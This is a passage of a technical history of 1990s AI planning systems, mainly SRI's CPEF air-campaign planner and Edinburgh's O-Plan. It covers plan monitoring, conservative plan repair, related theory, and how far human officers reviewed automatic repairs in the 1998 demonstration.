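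The user could also press a button to request a turn, inspect the plan, and restrict or fix a choice that was still open. In the demonstration, again on Pacifica, the user chose a specific truck for the town of Abyss and a helicopter for Barnacle, leaving O-Plan to select which helicopter. O-Plan could solve the problem alone, but it needed considerably fewer planning steps with this guidance.

These controls applied while O-Plan was generating a plan. They might have worked for repairs too, because the routine that fixed a broken dependency was very similar to one that could prompt the user to choose a method. With the setting on "ask", O-Plan could in principle have offered a choice between the tow truck and the helicopter. But the Edinburgh researchers demonstrated repair and user choice separately, so there is no evidence of how well a person would have chosen a repair while a plan was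 running.

Drabble and Tate acknowledged that even unhurried users had trouble. O-Plan explored several alternative plans as it searched, and could switch to another while the user was still thinking about the first. The user could not make it stay with a particular plan. The same problem had arisen years earlier with a version of Nonlin that planned the resupply of warships at sea. Users chose ships to suit a tactic they had in mind, and got lost when the program switched to a plan in which those choices no longer held. The developers added a "jotter" for notes on the tactic, and the program swapped the notes whenever it swapped plans. This helped users pick up where they had left off, but they still could not control when the program switched.

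Drabble and Tate concluded that O-Plan should distinguish the few options a user cared about from the many alternatives it generated internally, and that the user and program needed a way to establish which option they were developing. Tate, Dalton and Levine took this up at Edinburgh in *Generation of Multiple Qualitatively Different Plan Options* (1998), which describes a task assigner and a planner that exchange explicit information about tasks and options.

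## CPEF: how it tracked a plan and decided that something was wrong

In Cypress, a fixed rule inside the executor determined when to replan. For CPEF, SRI built a separate component, the Plan Manager, to make that decision and to respond to problems other than failed goals. The Plan Manager had less information to work with than the Cypress executor, because people rather than software now carried out the actions.

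### The parts of CPEF

CPEF consisted of five programs that exchanged messages, together with a person who assessed how the campaign was going.

| Program | Job | Main messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plan Manager | Track execution, watch for relevant events, start planning and repair | Sends requests to the other programs; receives plans and reports |
| Planner | Produce and revise plans, following any advice from the user | Receives plan requests; returns plans |
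| Plan Repair | Oversee each repair and deal with the planner | Receives repair requests and news of the situation; returns the repaired plan |
| Plan Server | Store plans | Receives plans and queries; returns whole plans or parts of them |
| Simulator | Stand in for the real campaign | Receives requests to start or abandon a simulation; returns a report on each action |

The planner was SIPE-2 with an added module for handling advice. SRI built the other four programs on PRS, the executor from Cypress. The Plan Manager could follow several activities at once. If a pilot was shot down, for example, the Plan Manager could start a search and rescue mission and track it alongside the main plan.

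The simulator reported only on individual actions, such as whether a mission had succeeded. A person had to work out what those results meant for the campaign and could send the Plan Manager an assessment at any time. Myers expected other projects in the JFACC programme to supply automated assessments later.

McCormick, Belov and colleagues (2010), in *Plan Maintenance for Continuous Execution Management*, found it unclear how CPEF got from observations to the conclusion that a plan had gone off course. CPEF's design partly answers this criticism, since the system could match a report against a stored rule or count failed missions but relied on a person for any broader judgement.

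### Tracking a plan that other people carry out

CPEF used indirect execution, in which people carry out the plan and the software follows their progress through reports. In direct execution, a robot's controller commands a turn and can often sense at once whether the robot has turned. An air staff's reports may arrive late or never, so CPEF allowed three outcomes for an action: success, failure and unknown. SRI replaced PRS's methods for achieving goals and testing conditions with versions that waited for reports.

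The Plan Manager processed these reports in plan order. If action A1 came before action A2, the Plan Manager had to determine the outcome of A1 and respond if necessary before processing the outcome of A2.

Suppose that a strike on a radar is due at 06:00 and a raid that depends on it is due at 07:00. At 07:10 the raid's crews report that they have turned back, but photographs of the radar don't arrive until noon. Under this rule, the crews' report has to wait almost five hours. A report of "unknown" for the radar strike would presumably end the wait, since it counts as an outcome, but somebody would have to send it. Reports from parallel branches of the plan would not be delayed, because the plan does not put those actions in order.

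Myers acknowledged that a more general tracker would accept outcomes in any order. If something else failed during a repair, the Plan Manager fixed the first problem before dealing with the new one, which caused further delay.

PLEXUS, the tracking system that McCormick and colleagues built for a later DARPA air operations programme, inferred some missing reports. When an action started, PLEXUS marked the action before it as complete, because the plan required that action to succeed first. This avoids the backlog but can record a success that never happened. In the example, crews might set out on the 07:00 raid even though the radar was still working.

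SRI's simulator, SIMFLEX, did little to test CPEF's tracking. Myers calls it a "zero-fidelity" simulation. Users set how often actions succeeded, failed or produced no information, and how long they took. SIMFLEX kept no record of the state of the simulated world, so a failed attack on a radar did not by itself make the next raid more dangerous. After each report, it waited for the Plan Manager to confirm receipt before continuing. This kept the simulation from running ahead of the Plan Manager, but SRI could not observe how the Plan Manager handled many reports arriving at once.

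SRI intended to use SIMFLEX to test how quickly CPEF responded and how well its repairs prevented later failures, but DARPA ended the programme before SRI ran the experiments.

### What CPEF watched for

Besides tracking actions, the Plan Manager ran monitors, rules that each paired an event with a response. SRI had worked out three main classes:

- A failure monitor gives the response to a possible failure during execution. For example, it may call for a change to the plan for breaching the enemy's air defences if certain critical targets survive.
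- A knowledge monitor checks whether information needed for a decision has arrived. A staff might wait for a weather update before settling on aircraft and munitions for a mission.
- An assumption monitor watches a fact that the plan relies on but does not itself bring about. If a new threat appears, the plan may need another patrol. If an expected threat disappears, the missions meant to counter it can come out of the plan.

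Assumption monitors addressed Cypress's late discovery of failures. In the Rota example, a monitor on the transit approval could have started a response as soon as the news arrived, even before execution began.

Knowledge monitors were less complete. By the end of the project, SIPE-2 could postpone a decision when it lacked information, but SRI had not finished the link that would have made a monitor reopen the decision when the information arrived.

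Users could write monitors themselves. In the demonstration, one such monitor started the standard rescue procedure when it received a report of a downed pilot. But a plan with several thousand nodes relies on too many facts for anyone to list by hand, so SRI automated the creation of assumption monitors.

### Finding a plan's assumptions

The method used the record that SIPE-2 kept of how it had derived the plan. It also used a domain model, the body of knowledge about air campaigns that SRI's engineers had written in advance. It worked roughly as follows:

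1. Go through the tree of tasks and collect the conditions under which each chosen operator applies.
2. Keep the conditions that can change. Troop movements qualify, but geography does not.
3. Drop any condition that an earlier step in the plan brings about.
4. Drop any condition for which the domain model does not allow a monitor.
5. Give each remaining condition the response that the domain model prescribes.

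The third step removes many conditions. A large share of them are false when the plan is written because the plan is supposed to make them true, so monitors on them would trigger immediately.

Consider an invented plan with two steps. Step 1 disables an early-warning radar. In step 2, aircraft cross the sector that the radar covered and attack enemy bombers on their airfield. Step 2 has four conditions:

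| Condition | Can it change? | Does an earlier step bring it about? | Does the domain model allow a monitor? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airfield lies in this sector | No | – | – | Dropped |
| The radar is out of action | Yes | Yes, step 1 | – | Dropped |
| The weather over the airfield is clear | Yes | No | Not yet | Dropped for now |
| The bombers are at the airfield | Yes | No | Yes | Monitored |

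If intelligence reports that the bombers have moved, the monitor can start a repair before any crew flies to an empty airfield. The weather condition is based on an example from Myers, in which weather may change many times before a mission, so its state matters only in a critical period shortly beforehand.

CPEF's monitoring of the radar condition has a gap. If step 1 fails, the Plan Manager should detect the failure through ordinary tracking. But if step 1 succeeds and the enemy repairs the radar before step 2, CPEF would probably detect the problem only on reaching step 2, much as Cypress would have, because the method has created no assumption monitor for that condition. A user who foresaw the danger could add one by hand.

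Some assumptions were missing for other reasons. SRI had begun to let SIPE-2 fill gaps in its information with likely default values, but had not yet connected those guesses to the monitors. This was a serious omission for a system meant to work under uncertainty, because guesses are more likely to be wrong than confirmed reports. The engineers had also left detailed resource requirements out of the operators, because the knowledge base came from an earlier system with a separate scheduler. So a shortage of tankers would probably not have violated any assumption the method could find.

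Early warning has disadvantages too. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, first published in 2000, Boutilier (2013) challenged the practice of watching every future precondition and replanning as soon as one fails. Fritz (2005) lists Boutilier's three objections in *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the field: checking uses resources, observations can be mistaken, and a condition that is false now may be true again by the time it matters. For instance, a driver who hears of a traffic jam several hours ahead need not change route yet.

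Boutilier instead treated monitoring as a series of decisions under uncertainty. At each stage, the program chooses which preconditions to check, then either continues or switches to the best alternative plan. An exact solution soon becomes impractical because n true-or-false preconditions have 2ⁿ possible combinations, more than a million for 20 preconditions. Boutilier therefore solved the problem for each precondition separately and combined the results. According to Fritz, this approximation handled plans of hundreds of steps with little loss of quality. The method required the probability of each failure, the reliability of each observation and the value of the best alternative at every point in the plan.

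An air staff would struggle to supply those figures. CPEF's yes-or-no filters needed only what an engineer could specify in advance, but they didn't account for how likely a condition was to recover. If an ally withdrew transit approval in the morning and was expected to restore it by evening, the monitor would start the same response as for a permanent withdrawal.

Fritz also criticized SRI's approach for checking whether a plan was still valid but not whether it was still the best available. Carnegie Mellon's Prodigy did monitor the reasons for rejecting alternatives, although Veloso (1998) dealt with changes during planning itself.

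### Alert, repair or standard procedure

Once a monitor detected a violated assumption, the domain model determined what happened next. It prescribed one of three responses:

- alert the user
- repair the plan
- start a standard operating procedure

This choice also determined whether CPEF deliberately brought the problem to a person's attention. If the entry for a condition called for an alert, CPEF notified a person, who could decide what to do. If it called for a repair, the Plan Manager could start one without first consulting a person about whether the plan should change.

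Because the responses were fixed in advance, the program could react immediately and would treat the same event the same way each time. A commander's staff could also have read the entries before a campaign and objected to any they disliked.

But the engineer who wrote an entry in the domain model had to choose the response without knowing how much of the plan a repair would change. Suppose the entry for "new threat to a defended place" calls for a repair. That may be sensible when the repair adds one patrol from a squadron with aircraft to spare. Later in the campaign, the same kind of threat might require the planner to take fighters from another mission, and a commander would probably want to discuss that first.

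The entries also allocated authority. Air doctrine specified which commander could redirect a mission and whom that commander had to notify or ask. An engineer who wrote "repair" beside a condition was delegating part of that decision to a program, perhaps while thinking of it as a technical setting. Myers describes no procedure for commanders to approve the entries. Users could add their own monitors, but they would have had to know what the domain model contained to spot a poorly chosen response.

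Conditions that the domain model left out were even harder to notice. They triggered no alert or repair, so the officer's screen would look the same as if nothing had changed.

Alerting the user to every possible problem would not have solved this. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) argues that users soon ignore an assistant that does so, and cites a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. In the assistants that SRI built after CPEF, users could adjust the alert thresholds, which could also change from one mission to the next. SRI allowed this partly because much of what experts know about which news matters is not written down, and experts may disagree. CPEF's engineers had to decide which news mattered before the campaign, for every officer who would use the system.

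### When one failure is not enough

Earlier planning systems generally recognised only two kinds of execution failure, unmet preconditions and actions that did not have their intended effect. Myers considered this too narrow for air campaigns. In CPEF, the failure of a single action was neither necessary nor sufficient to start a repair.

A single failed mission was not sufficient reason to repair a plan, because good planners include spare missions. If a staff sends six missions when only four need to succeed, one failure is no reason to disturb the other five. CPEF could instead recognise an aggregate failure, a set of action failures that matter together although none would matter alone. One of its plans contained a group of missions against missile sites that blocked access to an important sector. The Plan Manager started a repair only if the number of failed missions in the group exceeded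 a set threshold.

As an invented example of how much the threshold matters, suppose six missions each have a 0.2 probability of failure, independently of one another. The probability that exactly k of them fail is C(6, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁶⁻ᵏ, where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k missions from six. The chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 74%.

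| Start a repair after | Chance if each mission fails with probability 0.2 | Chance if each mission fails with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 74% | 98% |
| More than one failure | 34% | 89% |
| More than two failures | 10% | 66% |

If the planners expected a failure rate of 0.2 and allowed for it, a rule that reacts to any failure would trigger an unnecessary repair about three times in four. Waiting for more than two failures cuts this to about one time in ten, but it can also miss a repair that is needed. The last column shows that if the enemy's defences are much stronger than expected and half the missions fail on average, the higher threshold produces no repair about a third of the time.

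These figures also depend on the missions failing independently, and bad weather can make them fail together. Suppose a storm stops all six missions on one day in five, and all six succeed on the remaining days. Each mission still has a 0.2 probability of failure, but the chance of more than two failures is now 20%, twice the figure in the table. The average failure rate alone is therefore not enough to set the threshold.

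A simple count also leaves out which missions failed. Two failures against the same vital radar may harm the plan more than three scattered across minor targets. Myers describes CPEF's rules for aggregate failures as a simple theory written for air campaign plans. SRI had planned a more general framework that could relate events by time, place or objective, but the project ended before SRI built it. The framework would have let a user ask for a response when more than two missions against one key air-defence installation failed, or when troops moved in large numbers after a series of overflights.

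McCormick and colleagues used a stricter rule in PLEXUS. If any action failed, PLEXUS marked the larger action containing it as failed, and then the plan as well. This made PLEXUS less likely to miss an early sign of trouble than a system using a threshold rule, but its users had to judge whether a plan with spare missions could still succeed despite a failure.

### When every mission succeeds and the plan still fails

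CPEF also allowed for unattributable failures, in which someone judges the plan inadequate although no single action or assumption has failed. A commander might declare that the attempt to breach the enemy's air defences has failed, even though every mission in it succeeded.

Myers gives two reasons why this could happen. The operators might describe the real world too crudely, so that destroying every listed target does not open the sector. Or the commander might be cautious and want more certainty than the plan provides before sending crews through, even if the operators are accurate.

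In CPEF, human assessors judged how well the campaign was going, so they could start a repair without identifying a broken step. A program could in principle make this kind of assessment with an evaluation function, a formula for scoring the campaign.

Human judgement was an important safeguard because CPEF's other checks, like those in Cypress and O-Plan, depended on the model. If a planning operator omits a backup radar, every report can agree with the plan while the sector remains dangerous. A person who hears from returning crews that something is still tracking them can recognise the problem anyway.

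But the safeguard worked only if the assessor had information from outside CPEF and time to consider it. An officer who judged the breach only by CPEF's list of successful missions would repeat the program's error. SRI did not test how often assessors would catch such errors, or how often they would order a repair to a plan that was working.

When a commander judged that part of a plan, such as the breach, had failed, the planner also had less information than after an ordinary failure. The judgment did not identify a broken condition for SIPE-2 to trace, so a person also had to indicate which part of the plan to replace.

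## CPEF: how a plan was repaired while it was running

CPEF repaired a plan by cutting out the part that no longer worked and planning that part again. The core of this method was much older. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a module in SIPE, the predecessor of SIPE-2, that inserted new goals into a damaged plan and called the planner to solve them.

### Roots and wedges

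SIPE-2 recorded which task each step served, so it could trace a broken condition to a particular task in the tree. Myers calls that task a root node. Its wedge consists of all the lower-level tasks that SIPE-2 had derived from it. A repair goes like this:

1. Find the root nodes, the tasks where the failures originate.
2. Remove each root's wedge but keep the root, because somebody still has to achieve that task.
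3. Generate a new subplan for each root.
4. If that is impossible for some root, move up to its parent and repeat steps 2 and 3 there.
5. Stop as soon as planning succeeds.

Here is a small invented plan, using tactics similar to those in SRI's scenario:

- Make the sector safe for strike aircraft
  - Blind the enemy's air defences in the sector
    - Put the coastal radar out of action
      - Land a commando team, destroy the radar, collect the team
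    - Put the hill radar out of action
      - Land a second team, destroy the radar, collect the team
  - Protect the strike aircraft's home base
    - Fly a patrol over the base

Suppose the enemy moves a battalion to the coastal radar, and the commando operator applies only to lightly guarded sites. The root node is "Put the coastal radar out of action", and its wedge is the first team's raid. SIPE-2 removes the raid and looks for another way to do the task. The only other operator is an air strike, which can't be used on sites next to a hospital, and this radar is next to one.

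SIPE-2 therefore moves up one level, to the task "Blind the enemy's air defences in the sector". This task's wedge contains both raids, so SIPE-2 removes the second one too. Another operator for the task uses aircraft outside the sector to jam both radars. That operator's conditions hold, so SIPE-2 adds the jamming missions and stops, leaving the patrol over the home base unchanged.

The repair cancelled the raid on the hill radar, even though nothing was wrong with it, because the planner moved up to a higher objective and replanned from there. Each move up gives the planner more freedom but discards more of the old plan. If the planner moves all the way up to the top objective, it is planning from scratch.

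CPEF repaired plans asynchronously, as Cypress did, and then matched the new plan to the point execution had reached. In the example, the second team could already be on its way when SIPE-2 removes the team's mission.

Other researchers have used much the same method of moving up the plan tree. *Plan Repair* (van der Krogt and de Weerdt, 2004) describes repair as alternating between removing actions that stand in the way and adding actions that solve the problem. One of its examples is Replan, a 2002 system by Boella and Damiano. Replan removes the smallest subtree containing the invalid action, tries to plan that task again, and moves up the tree if that fails.

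### What SRI added to the method

The first extension let a user name any node as the root. CPEF needed this for unattributable failures, where SIPE-2 had no broken condition to trace. The user's choice of node determined how much of the plan could be replaced. In the radar example, one raid could be replaced if the user named the coastal radar, but the whole plan, including the patrol, could be replaced if the user named the top objective.

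When such a failure occurred even though every mission had succeeded, SIPE-2's model contained no reason to reject the old subplan. Cypress had handled a similar problem by barring the operator that had put the failed action into the plan. Myers does not describe an equivalent rule for user-chosen roots, so SIPE-2 could presumably have proposed the same approach again unless the user directed it to a different one.

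The second extension dealt with tasks whose number depends on the facts. An operator in CPEF's knowledge base, "Protect all threatened COGs", covered the friendly side's centres of gravity, the places or capabilities that a staff has marked as critical to defend. These differ from one campaign to another, so the engineers could not give the operator a fixed list of defence tasks. They wrote a template and a creation condition instead. SIPE-2 created a copy of the template for each set of values that satisfied the condition, so three critical places would produce three defence tasks.

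During a repair, SIPE-2 checked the creation conditions again. If a fact that had led to a task was no longer true, SIPE-2 removed the task. If a new fact satisfied the condition, SIPE-2 inserted another task and planned it. The plan could therefore grow or shrink even when no action had failed.

The third extension applied advice to repairs and let users change their advice during a repair. For this, SRI extended in CPEF a mechanism it had developed under ARPI, which made a minimal set of changes to a plan to reflect new advice. Before that mechanism existed, changing the advice meant regenerating the entire plan, with no guarantee that the parts the user liked would survive.

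A user's advice could greatly affect how much of the plan a repair changed. In Myers's example of failed missions against missile sites, a user could advise the planner to add a second neutralisation mission, or to change the overall plan so that it no longer needs access to the sector that the sites block. Adding a mission would probably leave most of the campaign as it was, whereas removing the need for access could change every later mission that relied on the sector.

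### The missiles and the carrier Kennedy

SRI's demonstration included a complete plan repair caused by news rather than by a failed mission. The campaign is set on a fictional island, and the aircraft carrier Kennedy is one of the places to defend. Its branch of the plan starts with no missions, only the placeholder "Unthreatened".

Intelligence has tracked a small shipment of Exocet anti-ship missiles to the enemy's side of the island. Early reports predicted that the missiles would go south, to Nojimsan airbase. A later report places them at Frans Kaisiepo airbase in the north, within range of the Kennedy. The staff expects an attack soon, partly because the carrier's aircraft are putting pressure on the invading force.

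The repair then runs as follows:

1. The demonstrator sends the Plan Manager a new fact, that there is a sea-strike threat to the Kennedy from Frans Kaisiepo.
2. The fact triggers an assumption monitor that CPEF created automatically from the plan. The prescribed response is a repair, so the Plan Manager sends a request to Plan Repair, which calls SIPE-2.
3. SIPE-2 checks the plan against the updated facts and generates a new goal, to defend the Kennedy against this threat.
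4. It plans the goal through four levels of detail and inserts a fighter patrol over the ship.
5. The new plan goes back to the Plan Manager, which installs it automatically.

This takes about a minute. The demonstration instructions include no step at which an officer approves the patrol.

The new goal concerned a particular line of attack, so CPEF seems to have generated defence tasks at two levels, first for each place and then for each threat to that place. This explains how the plan could already have a branch for the Kennedy but no protection for it.

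The example shows that CPEF could connect a new fact to the right part of a plan with several thousand nodes. It shows less about how CPEF would have handled raw intelligence, because the demonstrator's message already identified the Kennedy as the target. A person had to work out that missiles at that airbase threatened that ship, and express this in the form that would trigger the monitor.

SRI also ran this repair before the plan began executing, so the Plan Manager had no missions under way to continue or redirect, and the example did not test asynchronous repair. SRI demonstrated repair during execution separately. In that demonstration, an attempt to breach the enemy's air defences failed, and the program offered the user a menu of responses.

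In the Kennedy repair, SIPE-2 seems to have done more than add one task. Before the entry for the Kennedy, its log lists failed preconditions about air operations at two other bases, and eight goals for SIPE-2 to copy and insert, which were for defending four other places. Myers mentions only the added patrol, so it is unclear whether any missions for those four places changed. An officer would have had to compare the two plans to find out.

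### Why change as little as possible?

Myers gave two reasons for conservative repair: it preserves the continuity of the plan, and redirecting the people who carry out a plan can take a lot of resources. Small changes in the world should lead to proportionally small changes in the plan. Theory gives little support to a third possible reason, that repair is likely to be quicker than planning from scratch because most of the work is already done.

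Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, studied the question mathematically. They started with an old plan, a new problem and a number k. The task is to determine whether some plan solves the new problem and keeps at least k steps of the old plan. They proved two results that matter here:

- In the worst case, modifying a plan is no easier than planning from scratch.
- Modifying it conservatively can be harder. For some kinds of problem, a program can plan from scratch in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Keeping as many old steps as possible is nevertheless NP-complete, so no known method does it in polynomial time in every case.

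The second result holds even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. The difficulty arises because a conservative planner must find a working plan that contains as much of the old plan as possible, whereas a planner that starts afresh can accept any plan that works.

These are worst-case results, and Nebel and Koehler expected reuse to save time in some situations. But they concluded that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only if dropping a planned step does some harm. It did for an air staff, so their analysis supports Myers's reason for conservative repair but undermines the argument that it saves time. It also casts doubt on the hope that changes to the plan would be proportionate, because a small change in the goal can require a drastic change in the plan.

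CPEF tried the lowest root first and accepted the first subplan that worked, without checking whether another repair would keep more of the plan. In the radar example, jamming the coastal radar and still raiding the one on the hill would have preserved the second team's mission. SIPE-2 could have found that combination only if someone had written an operator for it, and even then it might have tried the full jamming operator first. Nebel and Koehler made a similar criticism of PRIAR, an earlier repair system whose designers described it as modifying plans minimally. "Conservative" is therefore better read as a description of where CPEF looked first than as a guarantee that it kept as much of the plan as possible.

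### Later experiments

Repair has done better in experiments than the worst-case theory would suggest. *Plan stability*, a 2006 paper by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, compared a repair method with replanning from scratch. Repair kept the new plan closer to the old one, which the paper called "stability", and could also be faster. In one set of tests on a delivery problem, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%. For an air staff those would be the hardest actions to change, since crews would be closest to starting them.

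Van der Krogt and de Weerdt also found repair faster than planning from scratch when they tested their own method on problems about moving balls between rooms and carrying passengers by rocket. The method's speed on the rocket problems varied greatly, depending on what else a change affected. Sometimes a passenger only had to board a different rocket, but sometimes the planner had to send a rocket to collect them.

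The closest recent test of CPEF's kind of repair is by Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*. They took hierarchical plans for planetary rovers, satellites and a factory, introduced one random disturbance into each, and gave three programs up to five minutes to repair it:

| Program | How it repairs a plan | Results |
|---|---|---|
| IPyHOPPER | Replans the task above the failed action, simulates the rest of the plan, and climbs if necessary | Often fastest on small problems; ran out of time on some large ones |
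| SHOPFixer | Uses recorded dependencies to find the damaged part before replanning it | More reliable on hard problems |
| Rewrite | Makes a new plan that must begin with exactly the actions already carried out | Usually slowest; solved every factory problem but only 60% to 85% of the satellite ones |

On the largest rover problem, IPyHOPPER repaired 36% of the plans and SHOPFixer repaired all of them. A simple climb can waste a lot of time on alternatives in the wrong part of the tree. SIPE-2's dependency records should have given CPEF some of SHOPFixer's advantage, but SRI never ran a comparable experiment. Zaidins and colleagues also warn against reading too much into Rewrite's slowness, because its original developers had aimed for a clear and correct formulation and had not yet worked on efficiency.

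Robotics researchers still favour keeping the parts of a plan that work. The planner in *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) keeps the actions that are still valid and generates new ones only where execution meets a gap. When the robot in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* finds an unexpected object, it responds much as CPEF did to the missiles. It first checks whether the remaining plan already deals with the object, and adds actions only if it doesn't. It completed 92.1% of its simulated tasks, 47.1 percentage points more than the systems it was compared with. The benefits for these robots are mainly higher success rates and less time spent planning or waiting, whereas CPEF's designers were mainly concerned about the effect on people.

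That difference is central to Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, a mathematical account of when to keep an existing plan. In simplified form, the model gives each option a score:

- Repair: V − Δ − r − σDᵣ
- Replanning: V − p − σDₚ

V is the value of the best plan now available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. Repair takes computing effort r, and replanning takes p. Repair would make Dᵣ changes to the old plan, and replanning would make Dₚ. σ is the burden each change places on other people or programs.

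Suppose repair would make 4 changes and replanning 24, and computing either plan takes almost no time. Repair is then better as long as the loss of quality, Δ, is less than 20σ. If nobody relies on the old plan, σ is zero and any loss of quality favors replanning. Faster planners therefore weaken the case for repair much more for a robot's private plan than for an air campaign plan, which other people rely on.

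Tewari's result is a theorem about a model, so it depends on somebody supplying a sensible value for σ. But it agrees with Yuan and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents, which Tewari cites, that no single strategy was best throughout. Full replanning, hierarchical repair and local editing each worked best under some conditions. Unless a user named a higher task as the root, CPEF started with the smallest wedge, even after serious damage that might have justified a fresh plan.

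### A small change can be hard to review

Fox and colleagues measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. If the Kennedy repair only added one patrol, the distance was 1, which is about as small as a repair can be. An officer would still need to know where the fighters came from, whether they had another job at that hour, and which tanker would refuel them. Not all of this information could be found in the plan, because CPEF's operators left out detailed resource requirements.

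The structure of the plan also matters. Tewari calculates the average number of actions that may need checking after one breaks as 1 + R/n, where n is the number of actions and R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. For twelve missions in a single sequence, each relying on the one before, the average is 6.5. If the same missions form four independent sequences of three, the average is 2, but a reviewer who sees only that "one mission changed" cannot tell which case applies.

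Large changes to a plan are sometimes easy to understand. For the last year of the project, SRI planned to let users give instructions such as delaying all missions in one sector by 24 hours. Such a delay might alter dozens of entries in the tasking order, but a commander could understand it from one sentence and would know whom to ask about the consequences. The number of changed actions is therefore a poor guide to how much thought an officer needs before agreeing to a change, although it is a reasonable guide to how many crews need new orders.

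### What "correct" meant

Myers states that the plans produced by this kind of repair were proven correct with respect to the domain model. This means that if the program starts from the facts in its database and applies the modelled effects of each action in turn, it reaches a state where the original goals hold. This check did not use SIMFLEX.

Myers calls this notion of correctness "somewhat weak" because unexpected events will usually occur during execution and the domain knowledge may be faulty. The Kennedy repair illustrates both problems. The plan counts as correct because, in the model, a patrol provides the required level of defence, but the proof does not establish whether real fighters would stop an Exocet or whether a second shipment is on its way to another base.

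Zaidins and colleagues show that even within a model there is more than one standard for whether a plan is still valid. For example, an operator might send bombers without an escort on condition that enemy fighters are grounded. If the fighters later return to service, the bombers can still carry out every remaining action, but the reason for leaving out the escort is gone. IPyHOPPER checks only the conditions of the actions, so it could accept this plan. SHOPFixer also checks the conditions of the operators above them and would reject it. CPEF kept such conditions in its plans and derived its assumption monitors from them, which put it closer to SHOPFixer's stricter standard.

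Even this weak guarantee could take a lot of computing. Myers therefore wanted future versions to also offer quicker repairs, based on ready-made rules for changing a plan. These repairs might introduce mistakes, so a checking program would run in the background and fix any problems it found. In an air campaign, crews could have started acting on a quick repair before the checking program found a fault in it.

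### New faults and the cost of switching

The Plan Manager didn't handle new failures until the current repair was complete, so CPEF could install a plan that was already out of date. For example, fog might close the jamming aircraft's base while SIPE-2 was replacing the commando raid with jamming missions. CPEF would finish the first repair, install a plan that relied on the closed base, and then start a second repair to remove the jamming missions. Crews might receive two changes of orders within minutes.

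Myers wanted the system to interrupt a repair and take account of new failures as they arose. That would have avoided the useless orders in this example, but a program that starts again after every report might never finish a repair during a busy period.

CPEF also did not model the time and further actions needed to switch plans, such as recalling a team and arranging transport for it. Myers points out that a commander may recognise that the current plan is no longer the best and still continue with it because forces have already deployed to carry it out. Tewari's model supports this behaviour, since the best policy when switching takes a lot of time and work can be to keep following a plan that nobody would choose if they were starting afresh.

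Conservative repair was a rough substitute for estimating how much disruption each change would cause. It tended to limit how many tasks changed, but it did not consider how disruptive each task would be to cancel. In the radar example, SIPE-2 would remove the second raid in the same way whether the team was still at its base or already behind enemy lines.

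## CPEF's 1998 demonstration: what the program changed itself and what it asked a person

CPEF's final demonstration takes an air campaign plan through one planning session and three disturbances, and a person plays a different role in each. Myers prints the operating instructions, including the menu choices and typed commands, so readers can trace where a person had to act and where the program acted on its own.

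SRI had shown two earlier versions. The first, in December 1997, used Granola, a scenario about a conflict among fictional states in the western United States and Mexico. For the second, in June 1998, SRI moved CPEF to Cyberland, the small-island scenario of the JFACC programme's second phase. Adapting the maps, targets and intelligence took four or five person-days. SRI had written the operators for campaigns over a large land mass, but they needed no changes, either because they were general enough for both settings or because they were too coarse to reflect the difference. In November 1998, SRI demonstrated guided planning, tracking and repair to Colonel Daniel McCorry of the JFACC programme.

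The table follows the final version. "Accepted" means deciding that the new plan or mission should take effect.

| Event | Who noticed the need | Who chose the response | Who accepted the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and plan review | The user, on seeing the first plan | The user, by changing the advice | The user, by loading the chosen plan |
| Intelligence update about missiles near the carrier Kennedy | A person interpreted the report; a monitor linked it to the plan | The domain model, which prescribed a repair | Nobody; the new plan loaded automatically |
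| Downed pilot | A person reported it; a monitor recognised the report | Whoever had written the monitor | Nobody; the rescue mission started automatically |
| Failed breach of the air defences | The demonstrator declared the failure | The user, from a menu of three options | Nobody; the new plan loaded automatically |

### The plan that a person reviewed

People had the most control at the start of the demonstration. The user loaded a prepared set of advice and added instructions to breach the enemy's air defences in Sentani sector and to use barrier patrols against strike aircraft. The user built each instruction in an editor by choosing from menus of permitted phrases, which prevented advice that the planner couldn't process.

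The user then steps through the first few levels of the plan. Pink text marks the decisions that advice has influenced. Clicking on a task brings up the advice that affected it, and clicking on a piece of advice highlights every task it affected. A reviewer can use these links to check whether and where an instruction made a difference.

The first plan is defensive. It puts patrols along the border, sends commandos against two isolated early-warning radars, and uses jamming to hide activity over Sentani. This saves strike aircraft for that sector, from which the enemy has launched a ground attack towards the oil fields. The user then turns off the advice to defend without pre-emptive strikes and turns on advice to attack runways and airbases, and SIPE-2 revises the plan to match. In the scenario, the user prefers the second plan because it considerably reduces the enemy's flexibility, even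 though it uses sorties that could have supported the ground troops.

The user makes this trade-off after seeing both plans. The chosen plan goes to the Plan Manager only when the user selects a menu command to send it. CPEF had no equivalent command for repairs.

The same command also creates the plan's assumption monitors. The demonstrator opens them for the audience afterwards, so the user accepts the plan before seeing the rules under which CPEF may change it. An officer could read the monitors before execution begins, but the sequence does not require it. In effect, loading the plan also permits any repair that a monitor might start.

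### A rescue decided in advance

In a simpler case, the demonstrator types a report that an F-14D pilot is down while the simulated campaign is running, and the hand-written monitor for such reports starts the standard rescue procedure.

There is a good argument for adding a rescue without asking a person, because it is urgent, commanders can agree on the procedure beforehand, and it adds a mission without rewriting the campaign plan. But the rescue could compete with other missions for aircraft, and a standing rule can't account for whether this is the wrong time to send them.

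The typed report places the pilot in "yuma-sector". Yuma is a city in Arizona, so the location looks like a leftover from the Granola scenario. If so, the monitor started the rescue without checking that the location belonged to the current campaign.

CPEF could also fail by not responding. According to the notes for demonstrators, a mistyped fact causes no error message. The expected response doesn't happen, and the notes advise entering the fact again. An officer who has just reported a downed pilot might assume that the rescue was under way, whereas a demonstrator who knows the script will notice that the response is missing.

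### The failed breach

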